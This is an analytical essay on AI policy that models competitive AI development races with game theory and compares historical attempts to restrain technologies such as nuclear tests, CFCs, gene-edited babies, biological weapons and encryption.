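In an invented example of near equality, an insurance company has 1,000 claims to process. Workers with an AI assistant cost $11,000, and their errors cost another $1,000. An AI agent alone costs $8,000, but its errors cost $3,500. The totals are $12,000 and $11,500, so a small tax change or one embarrassing lawsuit could change the decision. A year later, the agent costs $2,000 and its errors cost $1,000. The gap is now $9,000, which is too large for a modest subsidy to save the jobs.

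Good evidence would come from companies that try both on the same work for long enough to measure errors, supervision and the cost of unhappy customers. A short trial would make the agent look better than it is if its mistakes took months to surface. Researchers would also have to repeat the comparison with each generation of models, because the person's contribution could disappear, as it did in chess. A near tie in 2026 would be weak evidence if the gap had been widening with each new model.

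Tax differences between regions are a second kind of evidence. If one region made it 3% cheaper to employ people, and many firms there kept workers whom similar firms elsewhere replaced, that would suggest that assisting workers and replacing them are close in cost. If a 30% difference hardly changed anything, the costs would seem to be far apart. Another sign that they are close would be if firms of both kinds stayed profitable for years in the same market. For most physical work, people with good equipment are still the cheaper option, so the costs are closest in office jobs.

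Arthur's model also raises the question of whether each kind of AI improves only through its own users. An assistant and an agent often run on the same underlying model. If every new user of either one improved both equally, adoption would never change which is better for a given employer. Type R firms would keep choosing agents and type S firms assistants, and neither technology would shut out the other. There would be no accidental lock-in, but an early push toward assistance would also gain no lasting advantage, so a government would have to keep funding that push for as long as it wanted the result.

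Replacement could still become locked in for other reasons. Drago worries that once many workers can no longer pay for tools, assistance will become too expensive to revive. Expectations could also lock it in. Arthur suggests that a belief about which technology will prevail can come true even if it has little basis, so investors who are sure that agents will win may stop funding the alternatives.

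Skills can also disappear quickly. Maas describes how NASA had to re-engineer most of the F-1 rocket engine in 2013, even though it had kept every design document, because the original builders had made many adjustments by hand that nobody wrote down. He finds that such knowledge can fade little more than a decade after a production line closes. A company that replaces its claims staff with AI agents may find ten years later that nobody remembers how to do the work or how to tell when the agents are doing it badly. Employers can fairly compare agents with experienced workers only while they still have such workers.

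## Why rivals may keep racing when all would rather slow down

Even if AI could still develop in several ways, no single company or country decides which. The middle position's third premise is that today's companies and governments can make the necessary choices despite competing with each other. Harris expects clarity, a shared recognition that the present course is unacceptable, to make cooperation rational. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people decide, shows that this is true of some races but not others.

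### Two games that look alike

Suppose two developers each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. The invented numbers below represent how good each outcome is for a developer, counting money, power and safety together.

| What the developers do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |

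In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects would both do better by staying silent, but each gains by betraying the other. AI developers can face the same problem. If its rival holds back, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Even if both know the danger and tell each other they regret the race, racing is still better for each, because the payoffs already include the danger.

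In the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Here a developer that races while its rival holds back gets only 2, perhaps because rushing may make it lose control of what it builds. A developer now does better to hold back when its rival does, though racing is still the better reply to a rival that races. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint yields 3*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above 1/2.

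Two developers in a stag hunt can race for years simply because each expects the other to keep racing. If each learns that the other sees the same danger, both may become confident enough to stop. Harris's claim therefore holds in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

### What can replace clarity

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer's payoff is 1 point higher if it races than if it holds back, whatever its rival does. Inspection can cancel that advantage if the chance of catching a racer, multiplied by the penalty, is more than 1. The penalty must be above 4 if inspectors catch 25% of violations, but only above 1.25 if they catch 80%. Harsher penalties can make up for poor inspection only up to a point, because a company can't lose more than it owns, and a fine does little to deter a developer whose AI has already made it too powerful to punish.

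Customers can impose the penalty too. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of many rounds in which teams share a market in proportion to their speed, but a team earns nothing if people discover that its work is unsafe. Suppose carelessness doubles a team's speed. Against one careful rival, a careless team gets two thirds of the market instead of half, so carelessness is more profitable only if the chance of discovery is below a quarter. The threat of losing sales is a weaker deterrent when a team is close to a prize worth more than the whole market.

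Another remedy is to share the prize. If a developer that races alone has to give its rival more than 1 of its 4, it keeps less than the 3 it would get if both held back. The rival gets more than the 1 it would have got by racing too. Each developer therefore does better by holding back, whatever the other does. But this works only if somebody can make the winner pay, and promises to redistribute AI's profits have the same weakness.

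Repeated interaction can sustain restraint without an outside enforcer. Suppose each developer holds back until the other races, and then races forever. A developer that cheats gets a payoff of 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time, so cheating loses out if the chance of another round is above one third. If the rival needs an extra round to notice, the cheat collects 4 twice, and the chance of another round must be above 58% for cheating to lose out. If a developer could win everything in a single round, the threat of later racing would not deter it.

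Restraint also gets harder with more developers. If six developers each restrain with an independent probability of 0.9, all six do so only about 53% of the time. In a stag hunt, where one racer ruins restraint for everyone, each developer sees a 59% chance that the other five will all restrain, which is just enough to make restraint the better choice. With eight developers, the chance that the other seven will all restrain falls to 48%, so each would do better to race, even though each is 90% likely to restrain. Independence is a strong assumption, however, because a law can bind all the developers at once and a rumor of cheating can set them all racing.

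### How dangerous racing has to be

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, give a general condition for a race between two countries to be a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, the winner gets a prize *A* and the loser a smaller prize *B*. If either country hurries, both suffer an expected harm *c*. A careful country has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating a hasty one. Hurrying against a careful rival therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c*, and a game like the stag hunt if it is less.

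Hurrying raises the careful country's chance of winning from 30% to 50%. If the winner's prize is 10 and the loser's is 2, this adds 1.6 to the country's expected prize. If the loser's prize rises to 6, hurrying adds only 0.8. A larger prize for second place can therefore change whether hurrying is worth the risk, even if the danger from AI stays the same.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, expresses the boundary as a probability of disaster. If a rival pauses, a developer that builds superintelligence alone suffers a disaster with harm *D* with probability *q*, and otherwise gains a benefit *W*. Pausing is better when *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). This boundary is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

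The post answers Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can build a bomb without firing it, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics believe, building it and firing it are the same act. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. By the post's formula, that threshold holds only if disaster is no worse than winning is good.

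But crossing the boundary only makes an agreement possible, not easy. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good, a developer that puts the risk of disaster at 11% should pause only if it is about 90% sure its rival will. At a risk of 20%, it needs to be only 44% sure. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, that 44% becomes 62%. The fear of losing increases the trust that restraint requires, but as the post points out, it doesn't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

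The decision to race also depends on what leaders themselves stand to gain or lose, which may differ from what humanity does. One commenter on the post wrote that superintelligence could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who values that as much as they fear disaster would race at any risk of disaster below 50%.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of racing assume, a race to build it could provoke a war between great powers as well as a loss of control. They therefore see the race as a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that conditions for cooperation between the United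 States and China could emerge when the analysis includes accumulating risks such as misuse.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that each country wants its own AI to be powerful and its rival's to be weak. Any pause then makes a country worse off, and safety falls to the lowest workable level. This result follows almost directly from the assumption, which leaves out any concern about catastrophe. The assumption may still describe some politicians well, because defeat by a rival can seem more immediate than a loss of control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if they find falling behind unacceptable.

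### When one rival is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) considers rival countries of unequal strength. Aguirre, who would forbid AGI until somebody can guarantee its safety, co-wrote it. The paper assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing country wins, and measures the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The results below come from its formulas for a winner-take-all contest with little technological uncertainty. The clear leader has an 88% chance of winning if both countries behave the same way.

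| Cost of losing control | Evenly matched rivals | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2.5 | Both restrain if they trust each other | The leader restrains and the laggard races |
| 5 | Both restrain if they trust each other | Both restrain |
| 10 | Both restrain | Both restrain |

The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader holds back. A lead therefore makes caution easier for the leader but can tempt the laggard to take the risk of racing. Reducing the advantage of winning over losing encourages restraint whether or not one country is ahead. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, evenly matched rivals can both hold back once the harm from losing control is above 0.8, instead of 1.6.

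Roussel and colleagues think leaders increasingly recognize the danger, and cite the safety institutes that governments have set up and the declarations they have signed since 2023. These are weak evidence that a race would slow, because a government can found an institute without slowing AI development. Roussel and colleagues also treat each country as a single decision-maker, although a president who faces an election may care more about the next two years than about the country's long-term interest.

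### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of disaster.

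Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When nobody knows anyone's skill, a team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but its AI is more dangerous if it wins. These effects balance when safety equals the range of possible skill divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to make its AI safe.

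The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when the largest possible skill gap counts as much as giving up every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

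In this model, more teams and more enmity both raise the risk. When skill matters more, teams gain less from cutting corners. If the range of skill doubles, the risk for two bitter enemies with full information falls from 67% to 42%.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams don't know how skilled any of them are. When everyone knows every team's skill, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. If it is ahead by 0.1 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. A team that didn't know the race was so close would be more careful.

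There are exceptions. At an enmity of 0.5, the table shows less risk when every team knows all the teams' skills than when each knows only its own. And if skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own skill, adding teams can make the race safer. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a larger group is more likely to include a strong team that wins.

The model also makes restraint harder than it might be in practice. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a disaster no worse than a rival's success, so it has little reason to hold back. Each team chooses only once and cannot respond to what the others do.

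### When rivals can watch each other

Later models relax some of these assumptions. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, let firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. They also confirm that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort toward speed and raises the risk of doom. Mergers can therefore make the race safer, though they also concentrate power, which both Harris and Siddarth and colleagues fear.

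In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than AI can. When the best AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If that risk is low, racing is the only stable pattern. If it is intermediate, the firms could settle into either racing or keeping pace with safety research. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races.

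Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because the firms give up less by waiting for it. In one example, a firm's progress raises its own profits twice as strongly as it lowers its rival's. Restraint then becomes possible at a risk of 0.5 in the model's units if safety research advances half as fast as AI can, and at 0.1 if it advances 90% as fast.

If firms wait too long to slow down, AI gets so far ahead of safety research that the pause would have to be very long, and even firms that are evenly matched would rather race. A firm in the lead also has to let its rival catch up before both settle into the slower pace, so it can lose its advantage by slowing down.

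Fudenberg and Koh's result on secrecy seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. If a company can hide its best models in-house, it can race for a while before its rival responds. If safety research advances half as fast as AI can, a company that races secretly for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Unless the danger is high enough to deter racing by itself, a long enough delay in the rival's response makes restraint impossible to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest letting outside evaluators track what companies are developing internally.

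The two results concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are but can't do anything about their rivals' behavior. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has broken the pattern and can respond. An inspector should therefore reveal as much as possible about developers' conduct and as little as possible about their strength. This is difficult when the violation is building a stronger model, but an inspector could report that a developer stayed under a limit without saying by how much.

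### What rivalry has done to states

Besides the models, there is some historical evidence of the effects of competition. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, studied how quickly nearly 160 countries adopted 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, between about 1820 and 2008. They compared the rate of adoption with how concentrated power was among states, measured by population, military strength and industry. They expected governments to feel less secure when power was more evenly spread, and to do more to overcome domestic opposition to new technology.

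The data fit that expectation. When concentration fell one standard deviation below its average, a typical-sized change, the amount of technology per person grew by 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. Over a decade, that compounds to more than 70% instead of about 50%. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. When Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict, the effect grew by about 20%.

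Sweden's railways show how this could happen. Parliament had rejected state funding for them for more than 25 years, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Then the Crimean War broke out in 1853 and made Europe look much less secure. Supporters compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to fund the railways. By the early 1870s, they took almost 15% of government revenue.

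This supports Dafoe's theory that competition pushes societies toward technologies that make them powerful, but it is limited evidence about AI. The study covers adoption rather than invention, and for these technologies Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration of power and the pace of invention. It is also hard to be sure what caused the waves of adoption, because there is only one history to study and power shifted slowly while much else was changing. And the Swedes who feared cholera were wrong, since railways were good for the country that built them. Rivalry overcame opposition to a useful technology in that case, but it might not overcome a justified fear that a technology could destroy whoever built it.

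Milner and Solstad also mention that the United States and the Soviet Union, though bitter rivals, worked together during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear technology. The two countries held much of the world's power at the time. Their cooperation fits the calculation for six developers, since it is easier to keep two parties in an agreement than eight.

### Why developers sometimes hold back

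AI developers sometimes give up an advantage voluntarily, which they would never do in a pure prisoner's dilemma. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic released its model Mythos only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), one partner used it to fix more security flaws in the Firefox browser in a month than in all of 2025.

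These delays show that developers don't always rush to market. They are weaker evidence about the race to build more capable AI, because a company can keep a model from the public while using it to develop the next one. A limited release can also be good business if it prevents a scandal or wins the trust of large customers.

Liability and reputation make some restraint profitable, as with Waymo's cautious approach to self-driving cars. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer that expected lawsuits and lost customers to reduce its payoff from racing by more than 1 would hold back without any agreement. But these incentives do much less to prevent a rare catastrophe or a danger inside a laboratory.

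It is also uncertain whether the winner would take everything. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, expects that a rival a few months behind could stay behind permanently. He therefore thinks any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable. Anthropic expects a continuing contest and objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. So far, rivals have usually followed a leading model within months. If that continues, a party that breaks an agreement would gain less and would have to face the others' response, so agreements would be easier to sustain. But Aschenbrenner could be right if AI begins to improve itself quickly.

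Anthropic nevertheless warns that a close race with China would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It wants tighter export controls on chips to give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. Such controls would also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Roussel and colleagues' model gives the proposal some support, since a country with a lead gives up less by being careful. But it also shows how a country that has fallen behind might take greater risks to catch up, so a lead helps most if the leader uses it to offer an agreement.

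### Which game developers are in

Whether a race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends mainly on how dangerous the people in charge think racing is and how much they would gain by finishing first. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has good reason to see a stag hunt. A chief executive who puts the chance at 1%, or a minister who thinks only about military defeat, may see a prisoner's dilemma.

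Rivals may disagree about how much they would gain by racing. Suppose one developer sees the danger and values racing alone at 2, while another doesn't see it and values racing alone at 4. The second will race whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will race too, because it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A single important rival that doesn't see the danger can therefore keep everyone racing, and so can a false belief that such a rival exists. People who act responsibly may also disagree about what is safe, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, so one developer's honest judgment can look like cheating to another.

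Harris's campaign for clarity could correct a leader's false belief about a rival and might persuade some leaders that racing is more dangerous than they thought. But it can't make an agreement hold if a leader understands the danger and still expects to gain by racing. Inspection makes penalties possible in a prisoner's dilemma and gives each side a reason to trust the other in a stag hunt. Governments can therefore start building ways to inspect developers before they know which game they are in, provided the inspections can expose a cheating developer before its lead becomes decisive.

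## When societies have held back a technology, and when they have failed

Rivals have sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology, in at least one case without inspectors. Harris cites three cases as evidence that people can do it again: the 1963 nuclear test ban, the 1987 Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, and limits on editing genes that children inherit. Barnett and colleagues cite failures, such as attempts to contain nuclear weapons and encryption software.

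Governments can hold back a technology by stopping all use of it, delaying it, limiting how many countries or companies have it, or pushing people toward a safer version. Even if governments seldom manage to stop a technology, they may still be able to delay, limit or shape it, and most proposals for steering AI require no more than that.

### Moving nuclear tests underground

The harm from nuclear tests was visible years before the ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes an American explosion in 1954 that was as powerful as 1,000 Hiroshima bombs. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation contributed to the death of one crew member. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that radioactive deposits were found in American wheat and milk in 1959.

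The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain spent years trying to ban all nuclear tests, but they couldn't agree on how to detect cheating. Instruments can detect an explosion in the open air from far away, but an underground one looks much like an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. They first asked for 20 visits a year, then for 8 to 10, and President Kennedy was willing to consider 5. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow at most 3. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His fear matches a result from the models of AI races, in which rivals benefit from seeing each other's conduct but may race harder if they see each other's strength.

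The negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty left out underground tests, so it needed no inspectors, and they finished it in 12 days. The treaty itself created none of the "infrastructure for mutual monitoring and enforcement" that Harris says people worked hard to create. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each side relied on the detection systems it already had, and better ones came later.

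The three governments gave up very little. They could still test weapons underground, and about 70% of the world's 2,056 nuclear tests took place after 1963, according to yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the open air for years. But fallout, which had alarmed the public, dropped toward natural levels. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

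The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had already tried to pause nuclear testing without a treaty. They stopped in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. There were 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year. If either side can end a pause whenever it likes, the pause may only postpone the race.

A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear tests. It has never entered into force because nine key states haven't ratified it, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested since then. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Trump also accused Russia and China of testing, which they deny. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*,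 describes an American experiment meant to make muffled underground tests easier to detect. Negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban, and governments are still arguing about them.

### Replacing the gases that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica had thinned drastically. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the main CFCs by about half, and later to end it almost entirely.

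Phasing out CFCs took less sacrifice because chemical companies could develop other gases that did the same jobs. A few large producers dominated the market, and the biggest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. The treaty also gave countries reasons to join, and every country eventually did. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch. These are two of the remedies for a prisoner's dilemma, penalizing those who race and sharing the gains with those who hold back.

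A factory could still make CFCs in secret, but the gas ends up in the atmosphere, where scientists measure it. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Detection took more than five years, which was tolerable because ozone damage builds up slowly. An AI developer that cheated for five years could be far ahead by the time anyone noticed.

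The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success of Harris's three cases, and it nearly stopped a technology altogether. But it is weaker evidence that rivals will give up something they badly want. The research group AI Impacts collects cases in which people resisted a tempting technology, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs only as a plausible case that the group hasn't investigated.

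### Gene-edited babies and human clones

Harris says that the United States and China "coordinated to prevent" research on editing heritable genes after people understood its dangers. Both countries restrict such editing, but they made their rules separately. China's science ministry banned the implantation of genetically modified embryos in 2003, with no punishment attached, according to the Genetic Literacy Project. Since 2015, Congress has barred US regulators from considering applications to implant edited embryos, through a clause it must renew every year. The closest the two countries came to coordinating was a 2015 summit that their scientific academies organised with Britain's. The organisers said that creating gene-edited babies would be irresponsible for the time being, but supported laboratory research.

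In its first serious test, the Chinese ban failed to stop the scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had helped create twin girls from edited embryos. Li (2026) writes in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology* that China had until then relied largely on administrative rules and ethical guidelines. A court sent He to prison for three years, and China changed its criminal code. Implanting edited or cloned embryos can now bring three to seven years in prison. But The Hastings Center notes that the offense falls under illegal medical practice, which leaves it unclear how the law would treat a qualified doctor.

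He Jiankui's experiment came to light because he wanted people to know about it. A clinic that kept quiet would be hard to catch, since a gene-edited baby looks like any other. For now, the temptation to edit embryos is small. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have doctors screen their embryos instead, and any benefit to a country from "designer babies" would take decades to appear.

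Harris is also wrong that the two countries prevented the research. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reports that scientists have edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, describes a New York startup, Origin Genomics, that hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. China could also allow clinical research of this kind later, since the rule quoted by Wang (2024), in *Ethical guideline issued for genome editing*, forbids it "at present". The two countries have so far delayed the use of gene editing to make babies, but they may not have stopped it.

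People have also refrained from cloning humans, with even less law to stop them. The United States has no federal statute against it, yet there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. Barnett and colleagues say this is because cloning offers no quick advantage, and they are probably right. A government that cloned its best soldiers would wait about twenty years for recruits, and could train ordinary ones in the meantime. But because hardly anyone was tempted, cloning is poor evidence for either side.

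### Larger temptations

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for harder cases, in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of them. One is geoengineering, which could cool the planet by, for example, spreading particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has nevertheless prevented most research, including small experiments that would help show whether it is safe.

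Another case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had approval. The last case is nuclear power, where American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. Regulators have good reason to refuse, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful.

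These cases show that social norms and ordinary regulators can hold back technologies worth billions or trillions of dollars, and that restraint can do great harm if AI Impacts' estimates are anywhere near right. But AI Impacts has a serious doubt about its evidence, because most of the benefits would have gone to the public and it is unclear how much any company or government could have captured. A drug company can't charge for all the lives an earlier vaccine saves, whereas an AI company can charge for every task its agents complete.

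### Keeping a technology from everyone else

In two of the failures that Barnett and colleagues cite, a country tried to use a technology while denying it to others. From the 1770s Britain banned the export of textile machinery, and it also forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789, having memorised the design of a cotton-spinning machine, and soon helped build a mill in Rhode Island. Parliament lifted the last of the export ban in 1843. The ban may have delayed Britain's competitors, but it didn't keep them from industrialising.

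In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. It also promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that would have let officials decode private calls. Barnett and colleagues write that the government prosecuted developers. However, its best-known investigation, of the programmer Phil Zimmermann, ended without charges. His supporters printed his program as a book, which they could legally export and readers abroad could scan into a computer. The controls collapsed within a few years.

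Rivals were not trying to hold back together in either case. Foreign manufacturers and programmers had good reason to want the technology and gained nothing by helping to enforce the ban. These failures are therefore better evidence about export controls on AI chips than about a joint slowdown, and even the comparison with export controls is imperfect. A worker can memorise a machine's design and anyone can copy a program, but making an advanced chip takes a factory that very few companies know how to build.

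Nuclear weapons are their most important example, and the record is better than they suggest. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs that states started or considered, and finds that they abandoned most of them. Many of the countries that gave up their programs or never started one had an American promise of protection as a partial substitute. Inspectors could also watch for the large plants that make bomb fuel.

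Governments thus failed to stop nuclear weapons but did limit their spread. In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger, who carried out AI Impacts' case studies, argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because innovation usually happens in a few places that are hard to recreate elsewhere, while copying requires only that someone else has done it first. He adds that countries that flout international rules rarely attract the best researchers. These arguments are less reassuring for AI than for a technology with one dominant center, since China already has strong developers a few months behind the American ones.

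### A treaty that one member broke in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. It has no inspectors, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. President Nixon had already ended the American program in 1969. The United States lost little, because it had nuclear weapons, and germs are slow and hard to control on a battlefield.

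The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own biological weapons program, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program mainly from scientists who defected, the first of them in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992. Some Soviet officials had reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and a false belief like that can be enough to keep an arms race going.

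The treaty survived the violation. The United States never restarted its program, and according to Heninger no country openly has one now. But the treaty survived partly because the Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage from nearly twenty years of cheating. An agreement on AI might collapse after less than a year of cheating.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the eight main cases by the conditions that might explain why societies succeeded or failed in holding back a technology. Each technology's advantage is judged from the point of view of those who would have had to go without it.

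| Technology | Advantage given up | Substitutes | Who had to comply | Could others see cheating? | Was harm visible first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-air nuclear tests | Small | Underground tests | Three signatories at first | Yes, quickly | Yes | Shaped |
| CFCs | Small | Other gases | A few large producers, many users | Yes, within years | Yes | Almost stopped |
| Gene-edited babies | Small and slow | Embryo screening | Many clinics | Rarely | Partly, in laboratories | Delayed |
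| Human cloning | Small and slow | Ordinary reproduction | Many laboratories | Rarely | Partly, in animals | No confirmed case |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear weapons, for a few states | Most states | Rarely | Partly | Limited, with secret cheating |
| Nuclear weapons | Large and quick | An ally's protection, for some | Dozens of states | Often | Yes | Limited |
| Strong encryption | Large and quick | Poor | Anyone with a computer | Hardly ever | No | Failed |
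| British machinery | Large, within years | Poor | Foreign manufacturers, emigrants | Rarely | No | Delayed at most |

Whether restraint succeeded tracked most closely with how large an advantage the technology offered and how good its substitutes were. Restraint mostly held when people gave up little, even for human cloning, which outsiders would struggle to detect. Nobody stopped a technology that offered a large, quick advantage and had no good substitute. This supports Barnett and colleagues' narrower claim that governments can't make the world forgo such a technology.

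Verification seems to matter most when the temptation to evade a restriction is strong. Inspections of nuclear plants probably helped keep the number of nuclear states low, while officials trying to restrict encryption had no way to find every copy of a program. Visible harm helped create the political will for the test ban and the Montreal Protocol, but the destruction of Hiroshima didn't stop more states from building nuclear weapons.

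The effect of the number of parties is harder to judge. Three governments wrote the test ban, but nearly 200 countries now follow the Montreal Protocol. A large group can keep an agreement if countries lose a lot by staying out and gain little by leaving.

### How far eight cases can carry a conclusion

Eight cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. If each of the five conditions were either present or absent, they could combine in 32 ways, so most combinations would have no case. Many of the easy cases also have several favorable conditions at once. CFCs had good substitutes, visible harm and a few large producers, and no comparison in the table shows which of these the treaty needed.

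The failures are also few. Nuclear weapons, encryption and machinery are the three cases where the technology offered a large, fairly quick advantage and had no substitute that suited everyone. If governments had a 30% chance of stopping such a technology each time they tried, there would still be about a 34% chance that they failed all three times. The record is a reason to expect failure, but it doesn't show that success is impossible.

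People also choose which cases to cite. Harris wanted examples of success, and Barnett and colleagues wanted failures. Maas jokes that everyone loves "reference class tennis", in which people argue over whether AI is like electricity, social media or nuclear weapons. AI Impacts openly looks for cases of restraint by brainstorming and asking others for suggestions, so its list can show that restraint happens but not how often.

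A fairer sample would be hard to assemble because technologies that nobody built leave few records. The hydrogen bomb is well known, but few people have heard of the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a weapon some 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, or the American project to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communication. Verfassungsblog lists both among many technologies that governments dropped. Maas thinks people are too pessimistic about restraint because they have forgotten cases like these. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases, many of which need further study.

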